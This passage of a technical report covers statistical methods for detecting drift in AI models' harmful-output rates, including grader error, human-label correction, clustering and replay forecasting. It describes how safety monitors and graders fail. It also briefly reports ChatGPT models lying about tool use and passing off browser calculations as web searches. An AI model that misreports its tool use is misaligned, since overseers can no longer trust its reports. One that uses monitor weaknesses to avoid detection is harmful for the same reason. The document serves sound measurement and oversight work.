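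*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes a large improvement of this kind at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. Most flags from its language-model graders had become false positives. The company softened the grading instructions, chose a suitable model for each grader and ran graders several times, raising a flag only if every run failed the output. The share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% to 49%. For a rare harm, the grading-error factor is roughly 1 divided by the product of this share and the sensitivity. If the graders caught every failure, the changes would have cut the factor from about 170 to about 2. The graders caught every case in a synthetic set of egregious failures, but milder failures may be easier to miss.

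Running the grader repeatedly helps most when its mistakes are independent across runs. If each run wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, two independent runs would both flag the same harmless output once in 10,000 times. But a grader model that misclassifies an output once will often do so again, so the real gain is likely to be smaller.

### When the grader's errors change

So far the error rates have been constant. MagicSchool's changes also cut confirmed false-positive flags by 99%, so a chart of its flags would have shown a steep fall even if the products had behaved exactly as before. Write f for the false-positive rate and p1 for the new harmful-output rate. If the sensitivity changes by ΔSe and the false-positive rate by Δf between two measurements, the flagged share changes by

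(Se − f)δ + p1·ΔSe + (1 − p1)·Δf

Only the first term comes from drift. The last term is the most dangerous for rare harms, because it multiplies the change in the false-positive rate by almost 1. With the grader from the table, a rise in f from 1% to 1.1% adds about 0.1 percentage points to the flagged share. An operator who assumes that the grader is unchanged divides by Se − f, or 0.77, and concludes that the harmful-output rate has risen by 0.13 points. If the true rate is still 0.1%, the operator will think it has more than doubled.

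More samples make this worse, because the standard error shrinks while the bias stays the same size. At a harmful-output rate of 1%, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would report drift 19% of the time with 10,000 samples, 48% with the 45,300 samples from the table, 77% with 100,000 and practically always with a million.

Self-assessment is especially vulnerable because the monitored model is also the grader, so every update changes both. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, reports that sensitivity ranged from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest, at the same 1% false-positive rate. Suppose an update raised sensitivity from 78% to 96% while the harmful-output rate stayed at 1%. The flagged share would rise from 1.77% to 1.95%, and an operator still correcting for 78% sensitivity would read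 this as a 0.23-point rise in harm. The better grader alone would therefore produce an apparent rise larger than the whole drift in the running example. Zhang and colleagues present the improvement with each model as an advantage, which it is for finding misuse.

Kaplan argues that grader errors matter much less for detecting drift than for measuring a rate. The grader doesn't have to be accurate, or more capable than the model it grades, as long as it makes the same errors before and after the change, because the errors cancel in the comparison. In the formula above, ΔSe and Δf are then zero and only (Se − f)δ remains. For any grader that does better than chance, this term has the same sign as δ, and it is zero when nothing has changed.

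The argument is correct under that condition, but only the bias cancels. The grading-error factor still applies, and the relative change in flags is smaller than the relative change in harm. When harm rises by a fifth from 0.1%, the hypothetical grader's flags rise by only 1.4%.

Whether the condition holds depends on the model's outputs as well as the grader, because sensitivity is an average over different kinds of harmful output. For example, a grader with no false positives might catch 95% of blunt harmful answers but only 40% of those with warnings and disclaimers. At first, 30% of the harmful answers carry disclaimers. An update then raises the harmful-output rate from 1% to 1.2% and makes the model more cautious in tone, so that half of its harmful answers carry them. The flagged share rises only from 0.785% to 0.81%, which hides most of the increase even though the grader hasn't changed.

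The opposite can happen if the new model repeats the dangerous request when it refuses, and the grader reacts to the wording. A model's own text can greatly change how often a grader flags it. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) cites an Anthropic incident report in which a monitor flagged about 1% of a model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results.

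Kaplan supports the cancellation argument with a null test, in which two samples from the same model showed no difference beyond chance. This confirms that the grader treated the same kind of text consistently, but the argument also depends on the grader treating a changed model's text the same way, which the test can't show. Kaplan does acknowledge that a change would go undetected if it fell entirely within the grader's blind spots.

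### Freezing the grader and regrading old outputs

The simplest protection is to freeze the grader by keeping its weights, instructions and settings the same for every comparison. A grader that runs on a commercial service can change under the same name, as can the model it grades, so the operator needs a model with public weights or a version that the provider promises not to alter. Self-assessment can't be frozen. Its flags can prompt an investigation, but a separate, fixed grader should then grade the outputs of both model versions.

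A frozen grader becomes outdated, and eventually the operator will want a better one. The operator should therefore store the old outputs, then run the new grader on old and new outputs together, in random order and without any sign of which model wrote them. Kaplan recommends keeping every reply for this reason, and used stored replies to add a second grader that scored them from 1 to 7.

Regrading also measures how much the grader has changed. The operator runs the old and new graders on the same stored outputs, so any difference in the flagged share comes from the graders. Only the outputs on which they disagree add noise. If they disagree on 0.5% of 10,000 outputs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07 percentage points, compared with 0.19 if each grader had scored a separate sample.

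Neither remedy helps when the new model's style causes a fixed grader to make different mistakes. To detect this, someone has to compare the grader's labels with correct labels for the new model's outputs.

### Correcting the grader with human labels

Prediction-powered inference combines a large set of outputs that only the automatic grader has labelled with a small random sample that people have labelled too. In its simplest form, the operator takes the flagged share in the large set and subtracts the grader's average error in the small sample. If the grader flags 1.77% of a million outputs, and its flagged share in the small sample is 0.77 percentage points higher than the human reviewers', the estimated harmful-output rate is 1%. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to calculate valid confidence intervals this way without any assumptions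 about the grader.

With a poor grader, however, the simple correction can be worse than useless. At a harmful-output rate of 0.1%, the hypothetical grader's false positives add so much noise that the operator would need about ten times as many human labels as without the grader. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the grader a weight, λ:

estimate = λ × (flagged share in the large set) + average of (human label − λ × flag) in the small set

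A weight λ of 1 gives the simple correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ even if the grader is biased, so the operator can choose the weight that gives the least noise, which is about 0.07 in this case.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, worked out how many human labels this saves. If the large set is big enough, the saving is ρ², the squared correlation between the grader's labels and the human ones. For yes-or-no labels, their formulas for the variances give

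ρ² = (Se + Sp − 1)² × p(1−p) / (q(1−q))

which is 1 divided by the grading-error factor. In the running example the factor is 3.0, so the grader saves about a third of the human labels and 10,100 are enough instead of 15,300. At a rate of 0.1%, the factor of 18 means a saving of under 6%, from 154,000 human labels to 146,000. A cleverer calculation can't improve on this, because ρ² is the largest saving that any asymptotically unbiased estimate can achieve when people label a random sample.

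The operator can reduce the number of human labels needed by choosing how many flagged and unflagged outputs people label. This is stratified sampling again, with the grader's flag dividing the outputs into two types. In the running example, the best allocation takes about 16% of the human labels from flagged outputs, which make up 1.77% of the total. By the variance formula, about 4,700 human labels then suffice. The sample of unflagged outputs would contain about nine harmful ones, so the normal approximation is rough and the operator should check the power by simulation. People still need to label unflagged outputs, because those labels are the only evidence of what the grader misses.

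Another approach estimates the grader's error rates explicitly. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use it to certify that a model's failure rate is below a stated tolerance, T. Here the null hypothesis is that the model is unsafe, so the burden of proof is the reverse of the one in a test for drift. The procedure has four steps:

1. People label a small set of outputs, and the grader labels the same set, which gives estimates of Se and f.
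2. The grader alone labels a much larger set.
3. The tolerance is converted into a flagged share, f + (Se − f)T.
4. The model passes only if its flagged share is below that figure by a margin that covers the sampling error in the large set and the uncertainty in both error rates.

The margin in the last step can be large for rare failures, because an error in f shifts the threshold by almost the same amount. Measuring a false-positive rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 9,900 human labels on harmless outputs, and adding automatic labels can't make up for having too few human ones.

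Feng and colleagues also derive a condition for when their test has more power than human labels alone. If the true failure rate is close to the tolerance, the condition reduces to a grading-error factor below 2. The hypothetical grader meets this condition at a harmful-output rate of 10% but not at 1%. In their experiments, prediction-powered methods usually had more power than their test. They still prefer their test because it shows what kind of mistakes a grader makes, which helps in choosing a grader. They also found that prior limits on the grader's error rates can recover some of the lost power. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate from the same two kinds of data. Such limits are risky for drift monitoring because a range that was right for the old model may be wrong for the new one.

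The same concern applies to every correction in this group. Human labels on the old model's outputs show how the grader erred on the old model, so a before-and-after comparison needs fresh labels from both periods. The running example with an estimated baseline needs about 20,300 human labels from each period with a random sample, or 9,400 with the stratified one. Xie (2026) similarly writes in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that, in monitoring generally, the operator may have to suspend and rebuild guarantees that rest on earlier calibration once an alarm shows that a system has changed.

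All these methods treat the human labels as correct. Feng and colleagues note that people often disagree about safety, and that the true label may have to be estimated. If reviewers become stricter between the two periods, the correction will make their change look like drift in the model. Having the same reviewers label old and new outputs in one mixed batch guards against this, for the same reason it works for an automatic grader.

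## When samples are correlated

A sample holds less information than the formula assumes when some of its outputs are correlated, even if every label is correct. Logged outputs may come from the same conversation, and many conversations may come from one user or one automated campaign. In a test set, several prompts may paraphrase one question, and the operator may send each prompt more than once. In each case, if one output is harmful, others from the same source are more likely to be harmful too.

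### The design effect

Suppose the sample consists of independent groups of m outputs each, such as m turns from each conversation. Let c be the probability that an output is harmful given that another output from its group is. The correlation between their labels is then

ρ = (c − p)/(1 − p)

It is 0 if a harmful output reveals nothing about the rest of its group, and 1 if all outputs in a group always get the same label. To find the variance of the number of harmful outputs in a group, add the m separate variances of p(1−p) and a covariance of ρp(1−p) for each of the m(m−1) ordered pairs. The total is

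mp(1−p) × [1 + (m−1)ρ]

The factor in brackets is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. It multiplies the variance and therefore the number of labels needed.

In a mild case, the operator labels five turns from each conversation and ρ is 0.1. At a harmful-output rate of 1%, if one turn in a conversation is harmful, each of the others has a 10.9% chance of being harmful. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4, so detecting a rise to 1.2% takes 21,400 labels from 4,280 conversations instead of 15,300 independent labels. The design effect grows with group size. For test prompts built from templates, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that the same correlation gives a design effect of 1.9 with 10 prompts per template and 3.4 with 25.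 A group of any size provides no more information than 1/ρ independent labels, which is ten in this case.

Correlation can increase the number of samples needed far more if a few heavy users supply most of the harmful outputs. Suppose one user in 1,000 runs an automated campaign that produces 500 outputs a week, 40% of them harmful. Everyone else receives 25 outputs a week, of which 0.22% are harmful. The overall rate is 1%, and the campaigns account for almost four fifths of the harmful outputs. An operator who picks 600 users at random and labels all their outputs for a week gets about 15,300 labels. There is a 45% chance that at least one of these users runs a campaign, which would add about 200 harmful outputs and set off the alarm even if the model had not changed. The test's nominal false-alarm rate is 5%.

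The design effect in this example is about 150, so the operator would need 2.3 million labels from 91,000 users, including about 91 campaigns. When group sizes differ, a common approximation uses the average size for m. That would greatly underestimate the design effect here, because the average is 25.5 outputs per user and the formula cannot give a value above m.

Labelling one output per user removes the correlation but gives every user the same weight, so it measures the average user's harmful-output rate, which is only 0.26% in the example. The operator could instead draw single outputs at random from the whole week's logs. This estimates that week's harmful share without a design effect, but the share depends on how many campaigns happened to run. With 100,000 users a week, it would typically vary by about 0.08 percentage points between weeks, even with the same model and the same kinds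 of users.

### Clustered standard errors

The operator doesn't need to know ρ to analyse a sample that has already been labelled. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, and much of the later work on language-model evaluations builds on this advice. The calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract the sample's harmful share from every label, and add up the results within each group.
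2. Square each group's total, and add up the squares.
3. Take the square root and divide by the number of labels.

If the outputs in a group tend to be harmful together, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. The method also works for groups of unequal size. Miller calculated clustered and unclustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three question sets. The clustered errors were 3.05 times as large on DROP, 1.88 times on MGSM and 1.10 times on RACE-H. Squaring these ratios gives the design effects in the table below.

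The last two rows come from *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), which measured ρ directly. The design effects in those rows assume ten problems per group.

| Test | What a group shares | Average group size | Design effect | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | a text passage | 16 | 9.3 | about 0.54 |
| MGSM | one question in ten languages | 10 | 3.5 | about 0.28 |
| RACE-H | a text passage | 3.3 | 1.2 | about 0.09 |
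| GSM-Symbolic | a template for a maths problem | 10 | 7.7 | 0.74 |
| SWE-bench Verified | a code repository | 10 | 1.3 | 0.037 |

All five tests measure correct answers, so an operator can't apply their figures to harmful outputs. The figures do show that ρ can differ by a factor of 20 between kinds of group, so the operator has to measure it on their own data.

Clustered methods need many groups. Qiu tested a similar method that repeatedly resamples whole groups to see how much the score varies. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% with two repositories. With one repository they never did, because a single group can't show how groups differ. Qiu's remedy is to take ρ from earlier results. On SWE-bench, results from ten earlier systems were enough to predict to within 3% how much the typical system's standard deviation would change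 if the 40 tasks came from only two, four or eight repositories.

### More prompts or more repeats

Repeated answers to one prompt also form a group. Let x be the probability that the model answers a particular prompt harmfully. It varies from prompt to prompt and averages p. The variance of a single label then splits into two parts:

p(1−p) = variance of x + average of x(1−x)

The first part comes from which prompts the operator happened to choose, and the second from the model's own randomness. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them data noise and prediction noise. The first part's share of the total is the correlation ρ between two answers to the same prompt. If the model answers n prompts K times each, the harmful share has variance

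p(1−p)/n × [ρ + (1−ρ)/K]

Repeats shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so ρ is one third. Two answers per prompt cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

For a fixed number of labels, collecting one answer per prompt estimates the population rate at least as precisely as collecting several answers to each of fewer prompts. Repeats make sense when prompts are scarce or expensive. The best number of answers per prompt is √[(cost of a prompt / cost of a labelled answer) × (1−ρ)/ρ], where ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. If a specialist's prompt costs as much as 20 labelled answers, this gives four or five answers per prompt at ρ = 0.5 and about 13 at ρ = 0.1.

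Published safety tests suggest that many prompts tend to produce the same outcome when repeated, which favours testing more prompts over repeating each one more often. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of 20 answers to the same prompt 92.5% of the time. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) ran each prompt three times at temperature zero, and for several models a large majority of the prompts produced no failures.

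The same arithmetic limits what an operator gains by running a grader several times on one output. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 among a model's repeated ratings of the same item, so ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the model's randomness with fewer samples. In the example with evenly spread x, a temperature of zero rounds every probability to 0 or 1, which triples the part of the variance that repeats can't reduce. It also changes the quantity being measured. A prompt that gets a harmful answer 5% of the time at the normal temperature will usually get none at zero, and the same is true of a prompt whose rate has risen to 6%.

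### Pairing answers before and after a change

When the baseline comes from an earlier sample, detecting a rise from 1% to 1.2% takes 30,600 labels from each version of the model. Sending both versions the same prompts can lower this number. For each prompt, the operator subtracts the old label from the new one and averages the differences. A prompt that both versions always answer safely contributes zero, and so does one that both always answer harmfully. The variation between prompts therefore cancels out, and if the two versions have nearly the same x for each prompt, the variance of a difference falls from 2p(1−p) to

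2p(1−p) × (1−ρ)

At ρ = 0.5, pairing halves the requirement to 15,300 prompts. By chance alone, about 151 of these would get different labels from the two versions, with roughly equal numbers changing in each direction. If the rate rises to 1.2%, about 31 more prompts change from harmless to harmful than the reverse. The standard deviation of this difference by chance is √151, or about 12, so 31 is about the 2.5 standard deviations required for the test.

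Wang's data give some support for a ρ near 0.5. In more than 100,000 comparisons between models, the variance of a paired difference was usually close to p(1−p), half of what unpaired samples would give. Wang explains this with a distribution of x for which ρ is exactly one half. But all the data come from tests of correctness, and Wang did not adjust for groups of related questions.

Pairing works best when combined with averaging over repeated answers. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison to be significant at the 5% level. Either pairing or averaging over many answers reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

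Repeats eventually stop helping because an update affects some prompts more than others. Let ω² be the variance of the change in x across prompts. The paired estimate has variance (ω² + 2(1−ρ)p(1−p)/K)/n, and only the second term shrinks with K. Miller works through a case with 198 questions, evenly spread x and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' values. Going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 12.9 to 6.8 points in a two-sided test. (Miller prints 13.2 and 7.5, because the calculation uses 1/9 for ω² where the stated assumptions give 1/12.)

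If the prompts come in groups, the operator can add up the paired differences within each group and apply the clustered formula to the totals. Kaplan's drift test similarly pairs the answers to each paraphrase, then resamples whole questions with all six paraphrases kept together. Even with pairing, a very small test will miss small drifts. Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could detect only drifts of 11 to 23 percentage points.

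### Drift on these prompts or on all prompts

Suppose an operator sends each of 1,000 fixed prompts 50 times to both the old and new versions of a model. Two prompts that always got safe answers from the old version always get harmful ones from the new version, and nothing else has changed. The harmful-output rate on these prompts has certainly risen by 0.2 percentage points.

It is much less certain that the harmful-output rate has risen in the population the prompts represent. An update may make some prompts riskier and others safer. If both changes were equally common, two changed prompts would both be riskier a quarter of the time. To reach the 5% level in the coin-toss test used earlier for small counts, the operator would need five prompts that became riskier and none that became safer. If the update makes one prompt in 500 riskier and none safer, the operator needs about 3,400 prompts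 for an 80% chance of finding five riskier ones, however often the model answers each prompt.

Sometimes only the fixed prompts matter. Wang's example is a driving test with published questions, and a provider might promise that a model will refuse a specified list of requests. The right standard error then includes only the model's randomness. That standard error is too small for a claim about users, whose prompts are not on the list.

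Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, criticises several benchmarks whose error bars reflect only reruns of the same tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work at the command line, the published intervals did not overlap for 4 of 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When the intervals also accounted for the choice of tasks and of the software running the agent, they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

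Messing also found that ordinary standard errors, which do allow for the choice of test items, are typically 40–60% too small, so the true variance is about three to six times the reported one. In a later version of the paper, the shortfall is 53–70% in the safety and ideology examples. It arises mainly because ordinary standard errors ignore how much a score depends on the choice of grader and the wording of instructions, rather than because of the groupings above. In a safety test with 141 items, disagreement among three grader models about particular items made up 44% of the total variance.

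When one grader labels every output, its quirks affect the whole sample. For this kind of error, the sample is effectively a single group, so adding outputs doesn't reduce the error. Messing shows this in a simulation based on grader models' scores for pairs of chatbot replies. The simulation treats the average over three graders and five wordings of their instructions as the true value. Ordinary 95% intervals from one grader and one wording contained that value about as often as they should with 100 pairs, but less than 80% of the time with 2,000. This problem probably matters less for measuring drift, because a frozen grader's quirks largely cancel between the two periods, as long as the new model's style doesn't change them.

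### Local asymptotic normality without independence

LAN also holds for many dependent processes, but dependence changes the information I in its expansion. If the sample consists of independent groups, I becomes the information in one group, and the number of groups replaces n. For a long sequence in which each label depends on earlier ones, *Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* (Shi and Rojas, 2026) defines the Fisher information rate as the limit, as n grows, of the information in the first n labels divided by n. The earlier power formula then applies with this rate as I.

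When labels are correlated, counting harmful outputs is not always the best test. Suppose harm comes in episodes, so that neighbouring labels have a correlation of 0.5, labels two places apart 0.25, and so on. This triples the variance of the count, so a test based on it needs 45,900 labels instead of 15,300. If the operator knows that the correlation will stay at 0.5, a better test mainly counts how often episodes begin. The information rate is 50 per label, compared with 101 for independent labels, so the best test needs about 31,100 labels. This advantage disappears if an update could also make episodes longer, because the operator would then have to estimate the correlation from the same data, and the best test would again need about 45,900 labels.

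In some processes, the amount of information stays random however long the operator samples. Suppose a method for getting around a model's safeguards spreads online, and each person who tries it passes it on to more than one other person on average. Chance events in the first few days can determine whether there are thousands of attempts or millions, and later data don't average this out. Such processes can have local asymptotic mixed normality, in which a random quantity J replaces I in the expansion. Power then depends on J. If J is equally likely to be half or one and a half times the planned information, a test designed for 80% power has 54% power at the lower value and 92% at the higher, an average of 73%.

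An operator would have to know how harmful outputs depend on each other, and how an update might change that dependence, to use an information rate for live traffic. Shi and Rojas can estimate the rate without a formula for the process, but they need a simulator that generates data at any chosen parameter value. A simulator for a deployed assistant would have to simulate the users as well as the model. Their theory also assumes a stationary process with a finite memory, and outcomes that never become too rare. The error in their estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the amount of simulated data, so halving the error takes eight times as much data.

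Clustered standard errors require much less, but the operator still has to know which outputs belong to the same cluster. Suppose each campaign in the earlier example spread its 500 outputs over 50 accounts. An operator who treated the accounts as separate users would calculate a design effect of about 4 instead of about 150, and the standard error would be too small by a factor of six.

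## When traffic and the serving system change on their own

An operator can overcome correlation between samples by labelling outputs from more conversations or users, but changes over time are harder to deal with. If users send riskier prompts than usual one week, the whole week's sample reflects it, and labelling more of that week's outputs only makes the estimate for that unusual week more precise.

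### The limit on what one week can show

Suppose the harmful-output rate of an unchanged model varies from week to week around an average of p, with a standard deviation of τ. If the operator labels n outputs from one week, the variance of the harmful share around p is approximately

p(1−p)/n + τ²

The first term is sampling noise, which shrinks as n grows. The second is the variation between weeks, which stays the same however many outputs the operator labels.

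In the running example, p is 1%. If the rate typically varies by 20% of its value between weeks, τ is 0.2 percentage points, and the two terms are equal at about 2,500 labels a week. Any two labels from the same week then have a correlation of τ²/(p(1−p)), or 0.0004. Such a small correlation would be hard to notice, but it means that a week's labels provide at most as much information as about 2,500 independent labels, even if the operator labels a million.

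An operator who ignores the weekly variation will raise many false alarms. With 15,300 labels a week, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% signals drift in 27% of weeks when the model has not changed. With a million labels, this rises to 47%, because the test can then detect nearly every week that is above average.

To detect drift in the model, the operator has to average over several weeks. If the weeks vary independently and the long-run baseline is known, the number of weeks needed for 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate is

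W = 6.18 × (τ² + p(1−p)/n) / δ²

The following figures are for a baseline of 1%.

| Labels per week | Weeks to detect a 10% rise, no weekly variation | Weeks to detect a 10% rise, 20% weekly variation | Weeks to detect a 20% rise, 20% weekly variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62 | 86 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 31 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 26 | 7 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 25 | 7 |

Detecting a 10% rise takes about 25 weeks, however many labels each week provides, because 6.18 × (20%/10%)² is 24.7. If the baseline comes from an equal number of earlier weeks, the requirement doubles to 50 weeks before the change and 50 after it.

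### How much rates vary in real traffic

The best public evidence on the size of this variation comes from Williams and colleagues, who tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. They compared how much each rate varied from week to week under one model with how much it changed from one model to the next. For the median category, the rate varied more within a deployment than it changed between adjacent deployments. Above the 75th percentile, the change between deployments was larger, so the largest changes came with new models.

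OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments while each model was in service, so some of the variation within a deployment may come from changes in the system rather than in traffic. The comparison leaves out GPT-5.4 because the data covered too little of its time in service.

Sampling noise probably contributes too. If the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations were spread evenly over the 52 days of sampling, each week had about 27,000. At 56 cases of harassment per 100,000 turns, that is about 15 cases a week. A count that small typically varies by 26% through chance alone, and counts for rarer categories would vary by a larger percentage.

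An operator can remove sampling noise by subtracting its variance from the variance of the weekly rates. If the rates vary by 33% and sampling accounts for 26%, the remaining variation is √(0.33² − 0.26²), or about 20%. This estimate is rough unless it is based on many weeks of data. An estimate of 20% from eight weeks is compatible with a true value anywhere from 13% to 41%, even if sampling noise is negligible and the weekly rates follow a normal distribution. Detecting a 10% rise could then take anywhere from 11 weeks to just over 100.

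### When slow drift looks like a change in traffic

Weekly rates are often correlated, because a school term or a popular new use of the assistant lasts for many weeks. If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring weeks and halves with each extra week between them, detecting a 10% rise takes about 73 weeks, compared with 25 if the weeks were independent.

A steady trend is worse still, because the harm labels contain no information about how much of it comes from the model and how much from traffic. Suppose that model updates raise the harmful-output rate by an amount a each week, and that a gradual shift towards riskier prompts raises it by b. The expected rate after t weeks is p0 + (a+b)t. The labels therefore have the same distribution whether the model or traffic causes the whole trend, and the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is always 1. A test that attributes the trend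 to the model 5% of the time when traffic is responsible will also do so only 5% of the time when the model is responsible, however many labels are collected.

A sudden change is easier to identify if the operator knows its date. Slow variation in traffic helps, because the weeks just before and after an update are then similar. With 20% weekly variation and unlimited labels, comparing those two weeks can detect a jump of 22% if neighbouring weeks have a correlation of 0.9, but only a jump of 70% or more if they are independent.

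The cleanest comparison is to run both versions in the same week and assign users to them at random. Apart from chance differences, both groups then have the same mix of prompts, so the weekly variation cancels out. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.2% takes 30,600 independent labels per version, the same as if traffic never changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which describes the faults of spring 2026, promises gradual rollouts for any change that might make the assistant less capable. These rollouts could allow such comparisons. But the method is unavailable to providers for changes they make unknowingly, and to outside users once the old version has been withdrawn.

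### Replay and reweighting

Replay separates the two causes by giving different models the same conversations. In the earlier example, 10% of prompts are risky, and the harmful-output rate is 9.1% on those, 0.1% on the rest and 1% overall. If an update then raises the rates on both kinds of prompt by a fifth, while the share of risky prompts happens to fall to 8.1%, the operator could see four different overall rates, depending on which model answers which set of prompts.

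| | Last month's prompts | This month's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.00% | 0.83% |
| New model | 1.20% | 1.00% |

The production logs contain only the old model on last month's prompts and the new model on this month's, and the harmful-output rate is 1% in both cases. Replaying last month's prompts through the new model gives a rate of 1.2%, which reveals the drift. If the old model is still available, the operator can replay this month's prompts through it to measure the traffic change separately.

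Replay also allows a paired comparison: both versions answer the same prompts, so variation between weeks does not affect the difference between them. The result applies only to the period the prompts came from, since an update could affect this month's prompts differently.

Reweighting needs no new replies. The operator sorts prompts into types, measures the new model's harmful-output rate on each type in current traffic, and averages the rates, weighting each by that type's share of the old traffic. In the example, the new model gives harmful replies to 10.9% of risky prompts and 0.12% of ordinary ones. Weighting these rates by the old shares of 10% and 90% gives 1.2%, the same figure as replay.

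Reweighting corrects only for changes in each prompt type's share of traffic. If risky prompts stay at 10% of traffic but become more blatant, the unchanged old model might answer 11.1% of them harmfully instead of 9.1%. The overall rate would rise to 1.2%, and after reweighting the whole rise would still appear to come from the model. A new kind of prompt also has no old share to use as a weight. If an automatic classifier sorts the prompts, a change in the classifier will look like a change in traffic.

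Large shifts in traffic also increase the number of labels that reweighting needs. If risky prompts fall from 10% of traffic to 2%, reweighting counts each harmful answer to one of them five times, which increases sampling noise. Detecting a rise to 1.2% from a known baseline then takes about 65,000 labels drawn at random from current traffic, instead of 15,300. Stratified sampling can avoid most of the extra labeling.

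### How well replay predicted ChatGPT's behaviour

Williams and colleagues tested replay as a way to forecast a model's behaviour before its release. Their study covers about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, all in their "Thinking" versions, between August 2025 and March 2026. The 20 categories include eleven kinds of harmful content, such as harassment and reinforcing delusions, and nine other behaviours, such as lying about the use of tools. The procedure has five steps:

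1. Pick user messages at random from conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Grade each reply for the known kinds, with fixed instructions, to obtain a forecast rate.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare.

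The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. None came from business accounts or programs that call the model directly, and none had attached files, so even a perfect forecast would describe only part of the model's use. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues finalized the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but they improved the replay system after the model's release.

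OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the work, reports that the forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, the forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some categories are hundreds of times as common as others, so the correlation could be high even if every forecast missed changes of the size in the running example.

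Replay was good at finding large changes. Among harmful-content categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. GPT-5.2 lied about its tools at a rate of 65 per 100,000 turns. The rate rose to 207 with GPT-5.4, and replay had forecast 198.

For smaller changes, replay did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same. Its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were more accurate than that assumption in only 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. The published rates imply a median error of about 1.5 for both methods. Some misses were large. For example, encouragement of emotional dependence rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000, while replay predicted 10.6.

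### Where the forecast errors came from

Williams and colleagues split the error into two parts by replaying GPT-5.4 on two sets of prompts, one from its own deployment and one from GPT-5.2's. On the first set, any difference between the replayed rate and the production rate must come from the replay system, apart from sampling noise. The difference between the replayed rates on the two sets measures the effect of changing traffic. The two errors multiply and can partly cancel.

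Most of the largest errors came from the replay system. With a perfect copy of the production environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The largest actual error was for calculator hacking, in which a model passes off browser calculations as web searches. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the production rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the prediction would have been much closer. Williams and colleagues suspect that such errors were mainly caused by a difference, which they have since fixed, between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves users.

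A constant error in the replay system matters less if the operator compares two replayed rates, for the same reason that a frozen grader's errors cancel. Replay gave harassment rates of 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the production rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Comparing GPT-5.4's replayed rate with GPT-5.2's production rate would have suggested a fall of about a third. Comparing the two replayed rates suggests almost no change, which is closer to the truth but still misses the 13% rise in production.

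The finding that traffic caused the smaller errors comes from one pair of models, with prompts collected only a few months apart. OpenAI warns that a new tool, a major product change or a world event could shift usage more. Williams and colleagues used long sampling windows to cover seasonal patterns, but their weekly data later suggested that the most recent prompts might have given better forecasts.

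Replay also covers only one reply at a time. The earlier turns come from the old model, so a new model that would have encouraged a delusion from the start may receive a conversation in which the old model pushed back. The rate of harm that builds up over many turns can therefore look more stable than it is. Simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments, but those experiments did not measure slow-building harms separately.

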